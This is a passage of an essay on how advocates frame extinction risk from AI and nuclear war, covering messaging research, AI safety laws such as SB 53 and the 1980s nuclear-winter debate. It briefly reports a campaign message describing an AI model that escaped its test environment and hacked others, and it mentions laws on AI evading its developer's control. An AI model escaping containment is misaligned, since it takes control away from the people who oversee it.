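MacAskill answered that advocates should try several messages, because different audiences respond to different ones and guesses about what works are often wrong. He also prefers to promote goals rather than means. People told to eat less meat for their health may switch from beef to chicken, which requires killing many more animals. Similarly, people who joined a movement only because they feared dying from AI might leave if AI progress slowed. They might also ignore the danger that someone uses well-behaved AI to lock in bad values. Or they might decide that the chance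 of AI making them immortal is worth the risk, and try to speed up its development.

One reader replied that anyone who works on AI risk has to accept the arguments about AI anyway, so starting with longtermism only adds a second thing to prove. That is a good answer about recruiting researchers, but it doesn't address MacAskill's last worry, which matters a great deal for a campaign to halt AI.

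Suppose a halt cuts the chance of AI killing everyone from 10% to 5%. Among 8 billion people, that saves 400 million lives on average. But about 60 million people die each year, and if safe AI could prevent half of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to up to 30 million preventable deaths. Someone who counts only present people should then oppose any halt longer than about 13 years. Adding the 32 billion future lives in Thorstad's high-risk model raises the expected number of lives saved to 2 billion, enough to justify a delay of more than 60 years. Many people who count only the living would reject the assumption that safe AI could prevent so many deaths. Still, MIRI wants a halt that could last a very long time, and an argument from present lives may support only a short one.

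### Allies and neglect

More people want to prevent extinction than want to improve the values of a distant civilisation. In Tremlett's symposium, a participant called OscarD concluded that work on extinction is likely to be more tractable, because it has more allies, but that work on values is likely to be more neglected.

MacAskill accepted the trade-off but thought neglectedness mattered more. He expected governments to spend heavily on extinction risks as the signs of danger became clearer, but saw almost no latent demand for work such as making sure that humanity puts distant star systems to good use. He also thought that tractability usually varies less between causes than neglectedness does, and that causes that look hopeless at first can prove tractable. Ten years earlier, he had been very sceptical that anyone could usefully work on AI takeover, and there was almost nowhere to work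 or donate except the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI. By 2025 he counted dozens of good organisations.

Tyler John, a grantmaker, warned that changing the long-term future often means taking power from powerful people, who resist. But few of them care who holds power in the distant future, so he suggested favouring changes that shift power only later. David Moss said a cause's appeal may depend on how specific it is. "Promoting democracy" might attract more people than "reducing risk from AI", even if extinction is the more popular subject in the abstract, though his early research did not support this.

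If a campaign makes a risk less neglected, that is usually a sign that it worked. Suppose a $10 million campaign leads a government to spend $1 billion on preventing engineered pandemics. The donor's next dollar in that field now does much less good than before, which is a reason to fund something else but not to regret the campaign. MacAskill's argument therefore applies mainly to where donors should give after a coalition has formed, and is a much weaker reason against building one.

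### How advocates see their own work

In *Existential Advocacy* (2024), the legal scholar John Bliss studied people who do this work professionally. He interviewed 53 people connected with more than two dozen organisations and spent time inside the Legal Priorities Project. Students and a visiting professor at Harvard Law School founded this non-profit in 2020. It began with a research agenda, moved into policy advice and then hired a small litigation team, which soon turned mostly to advising on proposed laws.

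Some of the people he interviewed saw themselves as part of a movement for social justice. One called it "the most inclusive movement, because it's trying to preserve everything". They also saw a difficulty that other campaigning lawyers don't have, since most of the people they want to represent don't exist yet and can't object to what is done in their name. When they raised existential risk, lawmakers often asked how anyone could think about it with "so many crocodiles closer to the boat".

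Bliss calls their approach the "priorities methodology". They start with a moral aim, choose a problem by its importance, neglectedness and tractability, and then pick the strategy with the highest expected value. This is unusually systematic, since earlier research that Bliss cites found that only 14% of public interest law organisations used extensive formal processes to make decisions.

The advocates he met thought the chance of the world ending soon was large enough to justify action, though none claimed it was highly likely. They valued doubt, dissent and slow deliberation. Scholars of social movements have found that mass campaigns depend on nearly the opposite qualities, such as strong emotion and a clear message. Many of the advocates worried that "going broad" would make existential risk a partisan issue and weaken their own careful methods.

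MIRI has taken the other side of that argument since 2023, with a confident message aimed at the general public. Each approach suits a different policy goal. A small group of lawyers can help improve the wording of a bill that a legislature already wants to pass, and public anger might get in the way. Stopping the frontier AI industry would impose huge costs on powerful companies, and governments seem unlikely to do that without strong public demand. Bliss's interviews don't show which approach works better, because he studied how advocates think and did not measure what they achieved.

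### The harms that laws name

Legislators have sometimes named extinction directly. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires federal agencies to assess existential risk. Bliss reports that the Act defines this as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. This definition excludes permanent tyranny and a collapse with no recovery.

Laws that put duties on AI companies set their thresholds at harms much smaller than extinction. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve an AI model that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. New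 York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

California's SB 53 sets its threshold for a catastrophe at 50 deaths, while Shulman and Thornley set theirs at 5 billion. Yet SB 53 covers loss of control, the route to extinction that MIRI fears most, and legislators could support it without believing that everyone might die. A company that has to publish how it would prevent an AI system from escaping its control must consider that failure whether it would kill 50 people or 8 billion.

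The low threshold is less helpful for deciding how strict a law should be. Fifty possible deaths can justify requiring safety plans and incident reports, roughly as SB 53 does, but not closing an industry, since cars kill about 40,000 Americans a year and remain legal. Someone who thinks published safety plans would raise each developer's chance of success from 80% to 90% can campaign for laws like California's without mentioning extinction, but someone who thinks only a worldwide halt would work has to convince governments that far more than fifty lives are at stake.

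## The dispute over nuclear extinction in the peace movement

Campaigners against nuclear weapons had the same disagreement in the early 1980s. Some thought the possibility of human extinction was the strongest reason to abolish the weapons. Others thought the evidence for extinction was poor and that talking about it weakened the movement. Both groups opposed the American strategist Herman Kahn, who had argued since the 1950s that a country could survive a nuclear war and should plan to.

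In *How Many Can Be Saved*, Kahn (1959) wrote that a thermonuclear war would be an unprecedented catastrophe but still "a limited catastrophe". He said its extent might depend on what a country did beforehand. He thought that for the next ten or fifteen years, a feasible mix of military and civil defences could come close to preserving a society like the prewar one.

His book *On Thermonuclear War* followed in 1960 and sold 30,000 copies. Nicoll's *Courtship Doctrine* summarises its main idea that nuclear wars can end very differently and a government should choose policies that lead to the least bad result. A war that killed a third of Americans and cost two generations of economic growth would be terrible, but clearly better than one that killed nine-tenths of them and cost a century of growth.

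Wohlstetter (2010) recounts in *Herman Kahn* that Kahn's evidence included the Soviet Union's recovery from the Second World War. Germany occupied an area with 40% of the Soviet population and industry, and the Soviet Union lost a third of its wealth but rebuilt in six years. This is weak evidence about a nuclear war, because the Soviet Union kept most of its industry and had years to adapt. Kahn admitted that nobody could accurately calculate the chances of extreme results from a missile attack.

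He also worried about defeatism, and in an extract from *Thinking About the Unthinkable* on the Hudson Institute's website he warns of "inadequate preparations (because they seem useless)". Twenty years later, a peace activist made a similar complaint about his own movement.

### Schell's case for abolition

Schell (1982), in *The Fate of the Earth*, dismissed talk of recovery after a full-scale war as dreaming. He calculated that about 300 one-megaton bombs could kill the 60% of Americans who lived in the most crowded 18,000 square miles. Tens of millions might survive a limited attack, but nearly all of the economy would be gone. Modern farming depends on the fuel, fertiliser, machinery and transport industries, which also depend on one another. A bus driver who had always shopped at a supermarket would have to work out how to grow food while already hungry.

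*The Effects of Nuclear War*, a report by the US Office of Technology Assessment, was less certain. It said that even a few million people could sustain a reasonably modern economy under favourable circumstances, if they could organise themselves.

Schell's argument that nuclear war could cause human extinction relied heavily on damage to the ozone layer. Large nuclear explosions produce nitrogen oxides, which destroy ozone and let in more ultraviolet light. He feared that this light would blind animals and kill crops around the world. He didn't claim that extinction was certain, and he accepted that there were good reasons to think it unlikely. But fallout and ozone loss had both surprised scientists, and he expected more surprises.

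Schell separated the deaths of living people from the loss of future generations, two years before Parfit published his comparison of the two wars. He illustrated the difference with a species that dies out without anyone's life being shortened. He called the stakes infinite because of the loss of future generations. Since "a fraction of infinity is still infinity", he argued, people had no right to gamble and should act as though they knew that using nuclear weapons would end the species.

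The political scientist Joseph Nye called Schell's argument "a verbal sleight-of-hand" (quoted in van Munster and Sylvest, 2021, *Nuclear weapons, extinction, and the Anthropocene*). Nye was right about the mathematics. If the stakes are infinite, a 0.1% chance of extinction is as bad as a 10% chance, so reducing the risk achieves nothing unless it reaches zero. Schell knew that abolition couldn't reduce it to zero, because people would still know how to build the weapons, so his argument, taken literally, gives no reason to prefer a disarmed world.

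The argument is stronger when it treats extinction as a large but finite loss. Suppose extinction would mean the loss of 40 billion lives, counting the 8 billion people alive now and the 32 billion future lives in Thorstad's high-risk model. Cutting the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.1% would then save 360 million lives on average.

Schell wanted countries to give up conventional as well as nuclear weapons and find a political way to settle disputes instead of going to war. As first steps, he proposed a freeze on deploying more nuclear weapons and, preferably, deep cuts in the superpowers' arsenals. Countries would keep to the new system for fear that rearming could lead to extinction. Kahn had already objected that a country could easily hide hundreds of bombs and would have an enormous advantage if the agreement failed. In *The Abolition* (1984), Schell replied that disarmed states could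 still deter one another because they would know how to rebuild their weapons. But he thought rebuilding might take months, and a country with hidden bombs would have the advantage during that time.

Only Jane Fonda's workout book outsold *The Fate of the Earth* at the time. Van Munster and Sylvest credit it with helping to revive the disarmament movement as the campaign for a nuclear freeze was gaining support in Congress. The Reagan White House coordinated a response to the book.

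### Martin's critique

Brian Martin, an Australian physicist and peace activist, thought the movement was making a mistake. In *Critique of nuclear extinction* (1982), he estimated that a major global nuclear war would directly kill 400 to 450 million people, mostly in the United States, Europe and the Soviet Union. Famine and disease might kill up to several hundred million more. About 4 billion people, or nine-tenths of the world's population, would survive.

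He examined the ways a war might kill everyone. He argued that most fallout would lose its radioactivity before it spread around the world. In *The fate of extinction arguments* (1983), he added that both superpowers were replacing their largest warheads with smaller ones, which put far less nitrogen oxide into the stratosphere. He also thought Schell's 10,000-megaton attack on the United States was practically impossible, since the whole Soviet arsenal was probably about 7,500 megatons. Using all of it against the United States would leave nothing for Europe, China or Japan.

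Martin's best argument was against "overkill", the popular claim that the superpowers could kill everyone on Earth several times over. The claim depends on deaths rising in proportion to explosive force, which they don't. If the Hiroshima bomb killed 130,000 people with the force of 13,000 tonnes of explosive, or ten people per tonne, then at that rate 6,500 megatons would kill 65 billion people, more than twelve times as many as were then alive. But a bomb a thousand times as powerful couldn't have killed 130 million people in Hiroshima, because only about 250,000 lived there.

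Martin then argued that exaggeration did political harm. People who think nuclear war means the end of everything may decide that nothing they do can matter, and he cited experiments in which strong warnings about dangers such as smoking changed behaviour less than mild ones. Belief in imminent extinction also leads activists to appeal to presidents and prime ministers, since there seems to be no time for anything slower. Martin thought such appeals were hopeless because leaders' power depends on the institutions that produce war. He wanted grassroots campaigns to change those institutions.

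His third concern was that a movement that expected everyone to die would have no plan for what governments would do after a war that most people survived. In one of his scenarios, a nuclear war in the Middle East kills a few hundred thousand people. The United States, many of its allies and the Soviet bloc declare states of emergency and round up dissidents, and normal politics doesn't return for years.

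Kahn wanted to prepare for the aftermath so that the old society could recover, while Martin wanted to stop governments from using the emergency to tighten their control. In a separate 1982 article, Martin suggested that factory workers practise disabling their machines, that communities practise hiding dissidents, and that activists keep a list of manual typewriters in case they needed an underground press. He believed such preparations would make nuclear war less likely, because leaders would fear losing power after one.

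### Pittock's reply

Martin repeated his argument in May 1984 in the newsletter of the Australian group Scientists Against Nuclear Arms. By then, researchers had identified the danger of nuclear winter. Martin accepted that a nuclear winter might kill several hundred million more people, but thought it would have little effect near the equator. He complained that nobody had studied simple responses, such as moving to the warmer coasts or eating grain instead of feeding it to cattle.

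The atmospheric scientist Barrie Pittock replied in the same newsletter that September with *Comment on Brian Martin's "Extinction politics"* (Pittock, 1984). He argued that smoke would probably reach the tropics within weeks and bring months of freezing weather to the people and ecosystems least able to cope with it, and that the effects might last for years. He added that violent storms would strike the coasts where Martin wanted people to go, and that nobody had enough grain to feed a couple of billion people for a year or two.

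Pittock also disagreed about what makes people act. In his experience, most people already felt helpless. To act, they needed to feel threatened or angry, and they needed hope, which the peace movement had to supply. He thought the possibility of extinction was the most radical argument available because it made the risks of nuclear deterrence unacceptable to any rational person.

Martin replied that the Australian government had already accepted that a nuclear war might destroy the world, and had used nuclear winter to justify keeping American military bases. The same scientific claim could therefore support opposite policies. He also warned that a movement that relied on the claim of extinction would be weakened if scientists later found the danger had been overestimated. He thought it was safer to say that nuclear war would kill many millions of people, which nobody could dispute.

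Pittock's case against deterrence required only that extinction was possible, while Martin's case for preparing required only that it wasn't inevitable. These claims were compatible, and a movement could have campaigned for abolition while also planning for emergency rule. But the two men contradicted each other on whether talk of extinction makes people more likely to act.

### How the estimates have changed

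In 1982, Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that smoke could reduce sunlight by a factor of 2 to 150 for several months. They feared for harvests but did not predict extinction. In December 1983, Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published the first detailed study of nuclear winter in *Science*. They found that after a war of several thousand megatons, temperatures on land could fall to between −15 and −25°C. In a companion paper, Paul Ehrlich and colleagues wrote that they could not exclude human extinction. They did not predict it, but their conclusion supported Pittock's claim that extinction was possible.

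The first model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air and left out the heat stored in the oceans. In 1986, Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model, found a milder and shorter cooling, and concluded that the most apocalyptic outcomes were extremely unlikely. Martin had warned about this kind of revision two years earlier. But survivors of a nuclear war would still face famine. A large international study, for which Pittock led the volume on physical effects, had concluded that the indirect effects of a war could harm more people worldwide than the explosions.

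Later work suggested that the danger would last longer. In 2007, Alan Robock and colleagues used a modern climate model to simulate a war that put 150 million tonnes of smoke into the upper atmosphere. In the simulation, the world cooled by an average of 7 to 8°C for several years and was still about 4°C colder after a decade. If that is right, Pittock was correct to expect years of cold rather than months.

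Lili Xia, Robock and colleagues added crops, livestock and fisheries in 2022. Assuming that international food trade would stop, they estimated that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people and one between the United States and Russia more than 5 billion, mostly through hunger. Roughly a billion of the 6.7 billion people in their calculation would survive the larger war.

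Other researchers doubt that so much smoke would rise so high. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a war between India and Pakistan with 100 small weapons and found that too little soot reached the stratosphere to cause a nuclear winter. Robock's group replied that Reisner's team had assumed too little fuel for the fires.

At Congress's request, the US National Academies reviewed the subject in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The report follows the chain of effects from the choice of targets through fires, smoke and climate to ecosystems and society. It finds large uncertainties along that chain, including how much material would burn and how high the smoke would rise. It calls for better data and models and does not settle on one forecast.

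Uncertainties like these multiply. If the estimates of the fuel burned, the share that becomes soot and the share that reaches the stratosphere are each three times too high, the estimate of soot reaching the stratosphere is 27 times too high, and 150 million tonnes becomes about 5.6 million. In the study by Xia and colleagues, even 5 million tonnes left about 250 million people without food.

| Estimate | Main effect of a large war | What it implies for survival |
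|---|---|---|
| Martin, 1982 | 400–450 million direct deaths and perhaps several hundred million more | About 4 billion survivors |
| Turco, Ehrlich and their colleagues, 1983 | Months of darkness and extreme cold | Extinction possible, but not predicted |
| Thompson and Schneider, 1986 | Milder and shorter cooling | Extinction extremely unlikely |
| Xia and colleagues, 2022 | More than 5 billion deaths | Roughly a billion survivors |
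| National Academies, 2025 | No single forecast | Depends on large uncertainties about fires and smoke |

The worst recent famine estimate leaves a billion survivors, more than 10,000 times the number at which Rodriguez thought extinction might become more likely than not. The estimate therefore describes a catastrophe short of extinction, though one large enough to make the chance of never recovering a serious concern.

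### The evidence for Martin's claims

Martin was right that nobody had shown nuclear war would probably kill everyone, and forty years of research hasn't changed that. He was also right about overkill. His estimate that nine-tenths of humanity would survive looks much weaker, because it depended on most of the harm staying close to the explosions. He acknowledged in his notes that scientists would probably find further major hazards, so he had less reason than he thought to treat the known effects as nearly the whole danger.

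The famine studies also undermine his claim that people who feared extinction were treating a problem for rich Western countries as a problem for the whole world. The United States, Russia and Europe together have little more than a billion people. If a war between the United States and Russia killed 5 billion, most of the dead would be from elsewhere, many of them poor people in countries that had no part in the war.

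His claim that talk of extinction breeds resignation was mostly conjecture. *The Fate of the Earth* was popular while the freeze movement was growing, which is evidence against the claim, although the book may have inspired some readers and discouraged others. Experiments on how fear affects action test the claim better than the history of one movement does.

Martin's claim that appeals to leaders are futile has held up less well. Arsenals have fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000, largely because leaders decided to cut them. Protest may not have caused the cuts, since the Cold War was also ending. But in 2024 Martin wrote that peace movements had arguably been crucial in restraining nuclear arms races. Those movements relied heavily on lobbying and marching, which he had earlier considered inadequate.

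Martin had better grounds to fear repression. Governments plan for their own survival in a nuclear war, and in his 2024 article he pointed to the surveillance and detention that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed about 3,000 people. A nuclear attack that killed a hundred times as many could plausibly lead to much harsher measures. It is harder to show that activists were unprepared because they believed in extinction. Many rejected planning because they thought it made war more acceptable, and they could have thought so whatever death toll they expected. Nobody has tested Martin's idea that a population trained in resistance would make leaders more cautious.

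In his 2024 article for the blog of the British network Rethinking Security, Martin still argues that billions would probably survive a full-scale war. He objects that the worst nuclear-winter scenarios assume attacks on many cities, while real plans give priority to military targets. This doubt is reasonable, though many ports, airfields and arms factories are in or near cities. His point that the effects depend on the season is weaker, because smoke that stays in the atmosphere for years would ruin several harvests whenever the war began.

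Martin now emphasises self-reliance more. He cites a New Zealand study which found that the country would probably have plenty of food after a war but would run short of imported fuel, lubricating oil and machine parts. He recommends local energy production and practice in making decisions together, which would also be useful in other disasters. One reader made the usual complaint about civil defence, that it gives people a false sense of security. That objection is stronger against blast shelters than against Martin's proposals, since local self-reliance is unlikely to make a general think a war more winnable.

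## How people respond to messages about extinction

Martin expected talk of extinction to make people give up, while Pittock thought it could make them act. Neither ran an experiment to test this. Psychologists and campaigners have since studied how people react to the idea of extinction, but their studies measure different things, such as whether a message catches people's attention, makes them more concerned, wins their support for a policy, or leads them to act, for example by writing to a politician. A message that does one of these may fail to do the others, because someone can be very worried about a danger and never do anything about it.

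### Which loss people find worse

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's guess that most people would find the first 99% of deaths a greater loss than the last 1%. They changed his three outcomes slightly, to no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. They used 80% instead of 99% to make recovery seem more plausible, and "no catastrophe" instead of "peace" because "peace" has pleasant associations.

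Participants first ranked the outcomes from best to worst. Most put no catastrophe first and extinction last, including 83% of the British control group. Only these people answered the main question, which was whether the difference in badness was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead or between 80% and 100% dead. The researchers described those who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

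Schubert and colleagues randomly gave 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States one of five versions of the question. They gave two of the versions to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | Britain | United States | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
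|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| People become infertile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Survivors have a very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

As Parfit expected, most people did not judge human extinction to be uniquely bad. To make participants think less about the victims' suffering, the researchers asked some about zebras dying out and others about humans becoming infertile instead of being killed. Both changes raised the share who found extinction uniquely bad in Britain, although the American result for infertility could have been due to chance. Adding a few sentences saying that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived roughly doubled the share in both countries, so many people had probably not been thinking about the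 future at all.

Leaving out the people who gave an unexpected ranking doesn't explain these results. Even if everyone left out of the British control group had found extinction uniquely bad, and no one left out of the "very good future" group had, the shares would still be 37% in the control group and 67% in the "very good future" group.

The control version doesn't mention whether the survivors recover, which affects the answer even for someone who cares a great deal about the future. If 8 billion people are alive, the smaller catastrophe kills 6.4 billion and extinction kills another 1.6 billion. With F in billions of lives and q as the non-recovery probability, extinction is uniquely bad when

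1.6 + (1 − q)F > 6.4 + qF

If a catastrophe kills 80% of 8 billion people and the survivors are certain to recover, the further loss from extinction is greater than the loss from the catastrophe only if humanity's future is worth more than 4.8 billion lives. If the chance that the survivors never recover is 50% or more, no future is valuable enough to make the further loss greater. Some people in the control group may therefore have been pessimistic about recovery rather than indifferent to future generations.

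The "very good future" version removes that doubt by having participants read that humanity recovers and then lives for a very long time without war, crime or sadness. About a quarter of the British and a third of the Americans still thought the first 80% of deaths made the bigger difference, and many of them presumably give little weight to people who don't yet exist. In *Psychology of Existential Risk and Long-Termism*, Schubert (2018) warned that this version was very strong and that a milder one might have less effect. He also described an earlier survey in which people expected the future to be slightly worse than the present. He found this encouraging, because it should be easier to correct people's pessimism than to change a deep moral conviction.

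The 86% figure comes from only 28 people, many of whom had probably heard Parfit's argument before. Still, the gap between them and the public is so large that people who work on extinction risk shouldn't use their own reactions to judge how others will react to a message.

### Where extinction ranks among other problems

People may agree that extinction would be terrible and still want their government to spend its money on something else. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), 251 Americans ranked eight public issues. Reducing the risk of extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes. Its rankings varied more than random rankings would have, which suggests that many people put it near the top and many near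 the bottom.

In one survey, 63% of 185 Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be "the very highest priority" of governments and society. The question mentioned no other issue. Polls that ask about extinction on its own will therefore overstate how important it is to voters when they have to choose between issues.

The median American in that survey put the chance of extinction within a century at 5%, but thought the chance would have to reach 30% before preventing extinction became the top priority. In China the figures were 15% and 40%. A 30% chance of losing 8 billion people means 2.4 billion expected deaths. Even a 5% chance means 400 million, more than six years of deaths from all causes worldwide.

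Coleman and colleagues tried to change people's priorities in two experiments. In the first, half of the 1,000 American participants began by considering a risk to a city of a million people. This made the stakes of extinction look larger, and the median chance of extinction they required before making it the top priority fell from 20% to 9.5%. But they were no more willing to put extinction ahead of healthcare, education and other issues. In the second, participants took a 10- to 15-minute lesson on multiplying the chance of an event by the size of its consequences. The lesson didn't change their priorities either, and it lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%.

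On a scale from −3 to +3, where positive numbers favour work on extinction, the control group averaged 0.54 in the first experiment and −0.68 in the second. That difference is about twelve times as large as the effect of the city question. The wording and order of the questions may have influenced people more than either intervention did, which is a reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from any single survey of this kind.

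These experiments suggest that an advocate could convince an audience that extinction is far worse than anything else without changing its spending priorities. However, participants weren't asked to choose between preventing extinction and preventing a disaster with survivors.

### Testing messages about AI

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) compared messages more directly in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They surveyed 1,063 Americans to see which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. The four researchers come from campaigning, communications and policy organisations (two from the Seismic Foundation, one from the agency Blue State and one from the Centre for Future Generations). They wanted to find out how to mobilise the public, so they had a practical reason to get the answer right, but they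 were also testing a strategy they favoured.

The study compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly selected messages and chose the most and least compelling. Jobs scored highest, children second and existential risk lowest. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it ranked last or second last in most groups and fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

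This method measures only how compelling people find the messages relative to each other. Someone who found all 18 alarming would still have had to call some of them the least compelling. The existential risk messages could therefore rank last and still move people more than saying nothing would. Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say about a subject. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, and different extinction messages might have done better or worse. The result is some evidence against Alexander's advice to tell people that AI might kill them, but it doesn't rule out that a more personal version would work.

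Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about existential risk, but not as well as those about jobs or children. This is the test's closest comparison between a limited catastrophe and extinction. It doesn't show that the smaller death toll made the difference, because weapons are also more familiar and easier to picture. To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to keep the cause the same and change only the number of deaths, for example by describing an AI-designed virus that kills either a tenth of humanity or everyone.

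Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why messages about extinction fail. People avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they pay less attention to things they can't relate to their own lives. All three are plausible, but the researchers admit they have no direct experimental evidence for any of them in the case of AI. They also used Google searches to measure attention, and found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed low after the well-publicised warnings of 2023, while searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply in 2025 after news about the death of a teenager who had used a chatbot.

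UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 experiment in which Anil Menon and a colleague told people that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Those told it was imminent weren't significantly more alarmed than those told it was decades away, which is some evidence against the idea that messages about jobs work because the danger feels close. In Trippenbach's focus groups, people rarely connected their own jobs with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Jobs, the most popular theme, may therefore produce less political action than its score suggests.

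Trippenbach's group still wants campaigners to keep catastrophes in mind. They hope anger about everyday harms will lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability rules, which would also help against larger dangers. They accept that it might instead lead only to age limits on chatbots. The plan is less useful to MIRI, because parents worried about chatbots have no obvious reason to demand a worldwide halt.

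A campaign can also combine present harms with future catastrophe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a message that worked with men and women on both sides of politics in focus groups in July and August 2026. The message began with jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children, then described an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with future catastrophe. No randomly chosen group heard a version without catastrophe, so it is unclear whether the ending helped.

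### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

Critics say that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States. Some participants read five headlines about existential risks, others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. Everyone then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were, or how serious they would be.

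Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms didn't consistently fall, and in the first experiment ratings of AI's ability to cause them rose by 0.18 points. The second experiment gave some support to the criticism that talk of existential risk distracts from immediate harms. People who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the result fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it didn't recur in the larger third experiment.

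In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. They rated the two about equal in impact, even though existential harms could end humanity. A ten-point scale may be too short to show the difference, but the result also fits Schubert and colleagues' finding that most people don't see extinction as a category of its own.

Hoes and Gilardi also asked about signing a petition and supporting regulation, but their main results concern beliefs. Their experiments are good evidence that hearing about extinction doesn't distract individuals from bias or lost jobs. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it could still distract institutions. Although a person can worry about both kinds of risk at once, a regulator with ten inspectors has to choose which problems they work on.

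### When fear leads people to act

Health researchers have tested frightening messages about smoking, disease and other subjects for decades. Kim Witte's influential theory is that people who feel threatened next consider whether they can do anything about it. If they think they can, they try to reduce the danger. Otherwise they try to reduce their fear, perhaps by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warning is exaggerated. In 2000, Witte and Mike Allen published a meta-analysis that supported this theory. Strong fear changed behaviour most when the message also convinced people that they could respond effectively, and caused the most defensiveness when it didn't.

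Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues published a larger meta-analysis in 2015, covering more than 27,000 people. Frightening messages raised scores on a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, so a typical person who saw one scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group. The messages worked better when they described a severe danger that the audience was likely to face, explained what to do, and asked for a single action rather than a repeated one. The researchers found no circumstances in which fear backfired.

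Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues used stricter criteria in 2013. They included only experiments that separately varied the threat and people's ability to respond, and that measured what people actually did. In the six that qualified, a greater threat changed behaviour only if people also felt able to do something about it.

This evidence counts against Martin's general claim that strong warnings lead to resignation. It fits better with Pittock's view that people needed hope as well as fear. But most of these experiments were about things people can do for themselves, such as giving up cigarettes, and nobody can prevent a nuclear war alone. When Coleman and colleagues asked who could meaningfully reduce the risk of extinction, participants rated governments an average of 5.8 out of 7 and ordinary citizens only 3.0.

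A message about extinction is already severe enough, but it usually doesn't tell people convincingly what they can do. Asking them to sign a petition or phone a politician does, and has the advantage of requiring only a single action. Fear is less dependable for a movement that needs people to campaign for years.

An online experiment with 1,200 Americans found a similar pattern for AI. A fearful message about existential risk raised people's estimates of the danger the most, but a hopeful message increased support for regulation the most, partly because it made people more confident that regulation would work. Fear had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development. Campaigners who judge messages only by how much they worry people could therefore miss the one that best builds support for regulation.

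People's ideas about how the world will end may also affect how they respond. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* describes a scale that a researcher named Billet and his colleagues devised to measure how soon people expect the end, whether they think humans or divine forces will cause it, how much control they feel they have, and whether they think the end will be good or bad. Someone who expects God to end the world at a chosen time has little reason to sign a petition about AI, even after a vivid warning.

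### From concern to action

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while no self-described expert raised theirs. The audience had chosen to attend, and there was no control group, but the results still show that a blunt message about extinction can increase a willing audience's concern, at least in the short term.

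People can support an AI safety policy without being especially worried about AI. In a survey of 1,007 likely American voters, described in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 56% were more concerned than excited about the growth of AI, but 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. An off switch sounds sensible whether the danger is a bank failure or human extinction. The question also didn't mention what an off switch would cost, and support might fall if it did.

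| Study | What people reported | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Schubert and colleagues | Which loss is worse | Moral judgement |
| Coleman and colleagues | How likely extinction is, and how it ranks among public issues | Concern and priorities |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Which message would most move them to act | Preference between messages |
| Hoes and Gilardi | What AI could cause, how likely it is and how serious | Mainly concern |
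| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | The chance of disaster, and whether it should be a global priority | Concern and priorities |
| AI Policy Institute | Feelings about AI and preferred policies | Concern and policy support |

None of these studies measured what people did afterwards. A campaign group could test this fairly cheaply. It could send half its mailing list a letter about extinction and the other half a letter about a survivable disaster, ask both halves to telephone a politician, and count the calls from each. People on a mailing list already care about the subject, so the result might not apply to the general public, but the test would measure what people do instead of asking them to predict it.

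## How funders and organisations divide their resources

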